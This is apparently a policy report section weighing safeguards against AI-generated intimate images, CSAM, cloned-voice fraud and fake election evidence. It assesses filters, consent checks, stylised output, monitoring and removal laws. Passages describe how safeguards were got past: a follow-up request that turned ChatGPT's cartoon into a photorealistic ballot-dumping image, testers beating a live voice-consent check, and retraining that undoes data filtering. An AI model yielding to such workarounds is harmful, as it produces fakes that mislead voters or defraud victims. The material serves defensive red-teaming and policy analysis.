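| Safeguard | Intimate images | CSAM | Cloned-voice fraud | False political evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds most basic failures, using photos of consenting adults | Limited to lawful stand-ins | Finds weak consent checks, if testers judge the voice as well as the words | Finds fakes that the company's rules forbid |
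| Delayed or limited release | Gives time to build filters | Gives time to build filters, but offenders prefer open models | Gives time to build consent checks and warn banks | Can keep a feature back until after an election |
| Provenance | Doesn't undo the injury, but may help trace the maker | May help police tell synthetic images from real ones | Helps investigators who have a recording | Helps if the mark survives and viewers see a label |
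| Filtering training data | Makes nudity harder to generate | Makes it harder to generate, but retraining undoes this | Almost none | Almost none |
| Consent checks | Strong if the person shown has to agree | None, because a child can't consent | Strong if the speaker has to take part | Protects politicians' likenesses, but not invented scenes |
| Less convincing output | None | None | Little, because customers want natural voices | Useful |
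| Account monitoring | Catches repeated abuse | Can lead to arrests | Catches accounts that clone many voices | Catches organised campaigns |
| Removal duties | Limit the spread | Limit the spread | Come too late for a phone call | Little, because the main US law covers only intimate images |

These entries are judgements based on uneven evidence. Researchers have tested filters and watermarks in detail, but there is little public evidence of how much consent checks or account monitoring reduce abuse.

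### Filtering the training data

Unlike most of the safeguards in the table, filtering the training data still affects a model after people download it. But the experiment by Creţu and colleagues showed that people can easily get round the filtering.

Filtering suits nudity because an image generator can be useful without producing it. It doesn't suit fraud, because a voice model that can read a bedtime story can also read a plea for bail money. It doesn't suit election fakes either, because they consist of ordinary things such as envelopes, ballot boxes and people in car parks. Filtering is therefore one more obstacle to making sexual images with a hosted generator, and one of the few obstacles available for an open-weight model.

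### Consent to use a face or voice

Consent checks range from a box that the customer ticks to proof from the person concerned. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box to confirm that the speaker had agreed, NBC Miami reported. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got round this. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which would have been hard to fake without a clone from another service. One company's check is therefore weaker while its competitors require no proof of consent.

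Those services may have improved since. A newer system, *Alania-2* (2026), clones voices in Turkish. For an instant clone, customers only have to state that the speaker agrees, and the developers acknowledge that this is the only protection against misuse. For a professional clone, someone also has to read aloud live, and software checks that the voice matches the speaker's. A fraudster who needs one convincing phone call would presumably choose an instant clone and avoid the voice check.

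Requiring users to tick a box won't stop someone who already intends to commit a crime. The Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a Florida man who impersonated a popular online streamer, partly by using AI to mimic the streamer's voice, and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

Consent is harder to check for pictures, because the person in an uploaded photograph often isn't there to agree. Before Sora closed, OpenAI let people register their own face and voice as a "character", choose who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their character, even other users' drafts, so they could discover misuse, which an uploader's promise of consent doesn't let them do. But this protected only people who had registered, and Sora eventually also accepted photographs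 of family and friends if the user said they had consented.

Where a service has no effective check, people have to find the copies themselves. Twenty-five French voice actors took legal action and got 47 unauthorised models of their voices removed from two American platforms, according to the OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026). Few private individuals could afford legal action over a cloned voice.

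### Making output less convincing

Two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI began turning requested images into cartoons, instead of refusing to make them, if they depicted election interference or might discourage voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the cartoons reduce the risk of people mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. The company's rules against election interference still apply to the cartoons.

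Refusing a request treats a satirist and a propagandist alike. If the generator offers a cartoon instead of a realistic image, the satirist can still use it fairly well, but it is of little use to the propagandist because a drawing of a man dumping ballots proves nothing. This works only when the harm depends on people believing the image is real, since a cartoon of a naked classmate would still humiliate her.

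A week later, Pearl (2026) described testing the safeguard for Gizmodo in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*. ChatGPT first drew a cartoon of someone throwing away ballots, but made a photorealistic version when he asked for one. The result looked a little staged, but he found it plausible enough that he watermarked it before publishing. ChatGPT had refused a similar follow-up request from a CNET reporter about a different scene. Google's Gemini refused Pearl's original request outright.

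These single attempts show that the safeguard was inconsistent on the second turn, which a test of single prompts would have missed, but they are too few to estimate how often it fails. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, told CNET that the aim was to add "another layer of friction", but that friction has to last longer than one follow-up request to hinder anyone who wants a fake. The Brennan Center's finding that ChatGPT answered the center's election-fraud prompts with cartoons may therefore overstate the protection.

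### Watching accounts for patterns of abuse

Some abuse is obvious only from an account's history. A user who uploads a photograph of a woman and asks to see her in a swimsuit may be the woman herself, but that can't explain an account that makes 40 such requests in a week, each with a different woman's photograph.

Making many attempts helps a person get past a filter, but it also makes the account easier to notice. If a monitoring system flags 10% of abusive requests and the alerts are independent, a person who makes 30 such requests has a 96% chance of triggering at least one alert (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). But if the system also flags 0.1% of harmless requests, an honest user who makes 300 requests has a 26% chance of triggering at least one.

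If the company waited for three alerts before acting, it would catch about 59% of the abusers and 0.4% of the honest users. Among a million such honest users, that is still about 3,600 people, so an employee should look at each case before closing an account.

OpenAI says it looks for patterns of misuse, including covert influence operations, and can restrict or end a user's access. It has published reports on its findings since February 2024. Such reports describe the operations a company caught, so they can't show what share it missed.

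Criminal cases offer more direct evidence. According to the technology policy site Techdirt, police have arrested people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. In those cases, monitoring came too late to prevent the images, but it may have stopped the same people from making more. Monitoring cannot stop people who run an open-weight model at home, and it is unlikely to catch a schoolboy who makes a single picture of a classmate.

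### Duties to remove images

The Take It Down Act, a US law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. According to the National Law Review, the request must include contact details and a statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual.

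An experiment on X suggests that a legal duty can make a large difference. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 in three weeks. The lead researcher, Qiwei Li, concluded that X responds to legal pressure, not to its own policies. That is a fair reading, although the experiment covered only one platform and predates the new duty.

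When the duty took effect, 15 of 16 platforms had some way to report fake intimate images, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. The exception was Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky seemed to require an account. Li points out that victims still have to search for the images, report them and start again when copies appear on another site. They also can't report images hidden from them, such as those in private groups.

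The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. It also warned 12 companies selling "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by having no process for removal requests. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation. The FTC was still inviting complaints in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the Act by early December.

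Prosecutors have done more. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports a seizure in June. NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, says in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the two domains were the first the government had seized under the Act. Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that the first person convicted under the Act received a 15-year sentence in September. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a fake image alone.

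Passing the law did not immediately reduce abuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three websites before and after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April, and Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual media, closed a week later. To estimate what would have happened without these events, the researchers built a synthetic control for each site. This was a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose activity had closely tracked the deepfake section's before the events, and they used it to predict the deepfake section's activity afterwards.

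On one site, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than predicted. A 4chan board for requesting sexual images received about 3,300 more. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from that board and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, co-workers and girlfriends.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity elsewhere instead of reducing it. In places they also say that the Act caused the increases, which is too strong a claim because image generators were improving at the time. That would have increased deepfakes without affecting the other sections used for comparison. On one site, the rise also began in March, before the vote. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so the study tests the threat of the law, not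 the removal duty.

Measuring the effect of the removal duty requires figures from the platforms. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to add the Act to their transparency reports. Useful figures would include how many requests they receive, how many they grant and how long removal takes.

Removal could also work better if it extended to the businesses that abusive sites depend on. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) recommends stricter rules for payment processors, file-sharing services and sites that host models, along with more consistent moderation so that users can't move to a laxer platform. Companies in Britain have another reason to act, because a company can now be criminally liable if a senior manager commits an offence within the scope of the manager's authority, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

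### Why layers add less than they seem to

Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful outputs and a developer adds another that also misses 5%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of the items they should block. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those items get past both. If the second filter misses everything the first one missed, 5% still get through.

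Most pairs of filters probably fall between these extremes, because some items are hard for any filter. Suppose 90% of harmful outputs are easy to recognise and each filter misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 41%. Each filter still misses 5% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%,

nearly seven times the figure of 0.25%. An attacker who has learned to produce only the hard kind would succeed about 17% of the time.

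OpenAI's published results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 allow a rough check of whether two filters in a real system miss the same images. In standard mode, the image filter missed 12.7% of unsafe images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If those errors had been independent, about 20 of the 685 unsafe images would have got past both filters. The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. The excess was small in both modes, perhaps because one filter examines the request and the other the picture. But these figures leave out any unsafe image that the AI grader also missed, and an attacker could search for requests that get past both filters.

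Layers that rely on the same information are likely to share blind spots. For example, a voice service might check the script before generating speech, check a transcript afterwards and monitor the text in each customer's history. All three layers would pass a harmless sentence in a stolen voice, and so would a fourth that checked the same text. A consent check would help much more, because it adds information that the text doesn't contain.

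Red teams should attack all the safeguards together to see what reaches the user, and also test each one with the others switched off to find failures that the others may be hiding. For example, if a prompt filter stops nearly every attack, an update could disable the output filter without changing the overall result. The developer would find out only when someone got past the prompt filter.

Testers should also record every layer that would have stopped each attack, not just the first one that did. The developer can then count the attacks that several layers all miss, instead of assuming that the layers fail independently.

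### An illustration: a service that clones voices

A hypothetical company plans to sell cloned voices in English and Turkish and wants to prevent customers from cloning the voices of people who haven't agreed. Before the service creates a clone, the speaker has to read a randomly chosen sentence live, and software compares the reading with the voice sample.

The company first tests this check on volunteers, with three accents in each language. For each of the six accent groups, red teamers make 300 attempts to pass as someone else. If all 300 fail, such attacks probably succeed against that group less than about 1% of the time.

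The company also measures how often the check rejects the real speaker. It sets a separate limit for each group of speakers because an average could hide a serious problem. If the check rejects 2% of 900 people with a common accent and 20% of 100 people with a rarer one, the overall rate is only 3.8%.

The first release is open to 200 businesses whose identities the company has confirmed, and each can clone up to five voices. The model stays on the company's servers. This group is unlikely to include many fraudsters, so the red team keeps attacking the service during the trial. Before the trial begins, the company writes down what would justify opening the service to more customers and what would make it stop creating new clones.

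| Measure | Admit more customers if | Stop creating clones if |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors who pass the consent check | None in 300 attempts in any group | A repeatable attack works and no fix is ready within a day |
| Real speakers whom the check rejects | Under 5% in every group | Not a reason to stop |
| Marked recordings that the detector finds after a phone call | At least 95% | Under 80% |
| Impersonation complaints that staff answer within a day | At least 95% | Under 80% for a week |
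| Confirmed frauds | None without a known cause and a fix | Three in a month by the same route |

Setting these limits in advance matters because, after launch, managers will have customers to keep and reasons to explain away a bad result.

From the first day, every recording carries an invisible watermark and a public detector is available. The company tests the watermark over phone lines, where many frauds would take place. A frightened parent won't stop to use a detector during a call, but a bank or the police could check a recording later. *Alania-2* reports that its developers label every response as AI-generated but do not yet watermark the audio.

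Two months into the trial, a man is able to clone his brother's voice because the software can't tell the brothers apart. The company withdraws the clone, adds pairs of relatives to its tests in every group and runs those tests on each later version. The Tech Coalition recommends using cases of misuse found after launch in this way, and warns that safeguards can weaken as models and products change. One incident should lead to several related tests, because a test that just repeats the original case might pass after a fix that works only for those two brothers.

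If the company reaches one of its limits for stopping, it first blocks new clones. It doesn't immediately switch off every existing voice, because a patient who can no longer speak may depend on one. Customers must have their speakers repeat any check that was faulty when they passed it, and the company suspends the voice of any speaker who doesn't. It can't recall recordings people have already made.

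### Cost, over-refusal, privacy and satire

These safeguards cost money, and small developers have less of it than OpenAI or Google, but some of the most useful steps are fairly cheap. The 1,800 impostor attempts in the example would take 60 hours at two minutes each. Staff who can answer complaints every day cost far more, and a company that can't afford them could offer ready-made voices but not cloning. The protections a developer needs should depend on the feature's risk, so a company that illustrates birthday cards shouldn't need the same ones as a company that copies voices.

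Adding filters can also increase over-refusal. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. Independent errors help the filters catch more harm between them, but also lead them to block more harmless material. Developers can limit over-refusal by blocking automatically only when the likely harm is severe, and otherwise asking for proof of consent or offering a stylised picture.

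Consent checks and account monitoring require companies to collect sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong, but companies can limit what they keep. *Alania-2*'s developers ask for separate consent to the voice comparison, don't store the numerical voice profiles it uses, and delete uploaded recordings seven days after training. However, if a victim complains a month later, the original recording may be gone. Keeping the consent record for longer than the recording is a reasonable compromise, since it shows who claimed to have permission without preserving another copy of the voice.

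Safeguards can also suppress lawful satire and commentary. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* reports that the Tow Center at Columbia University asked six generators for pictures of 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything, Sora was highly restrictive, and ChatGPT's image generator at the time allowed about half of the figures. What a satirist could make therefore depended heavily on the tool. Stylised output is a good solution, because political satire seldom needs to pass for a photograph.

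Removal laws may lead platforms to take down lawful posts. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the Take It Down Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never", because they risk large fines for leaving an image up but none for removing a lawful one in good faith. She worries about false reports against trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech. The Act covers only intimate images, so most political satire is outside it, but a platform with 48 hours to decide may not check carefully. Platforms could notify people whose posts they remove, let them appeal and publish how often appeals succeed. Lawful posts would still be offline for a time, but that does less harm than leaving a fake nude picture online for the same period.

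Laws against the tools themselves can also be too broad. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt is scathing about Grok's conduct but argues that the law is far too broad. A ban limited to sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented would protect the same victims and still allow most satire.
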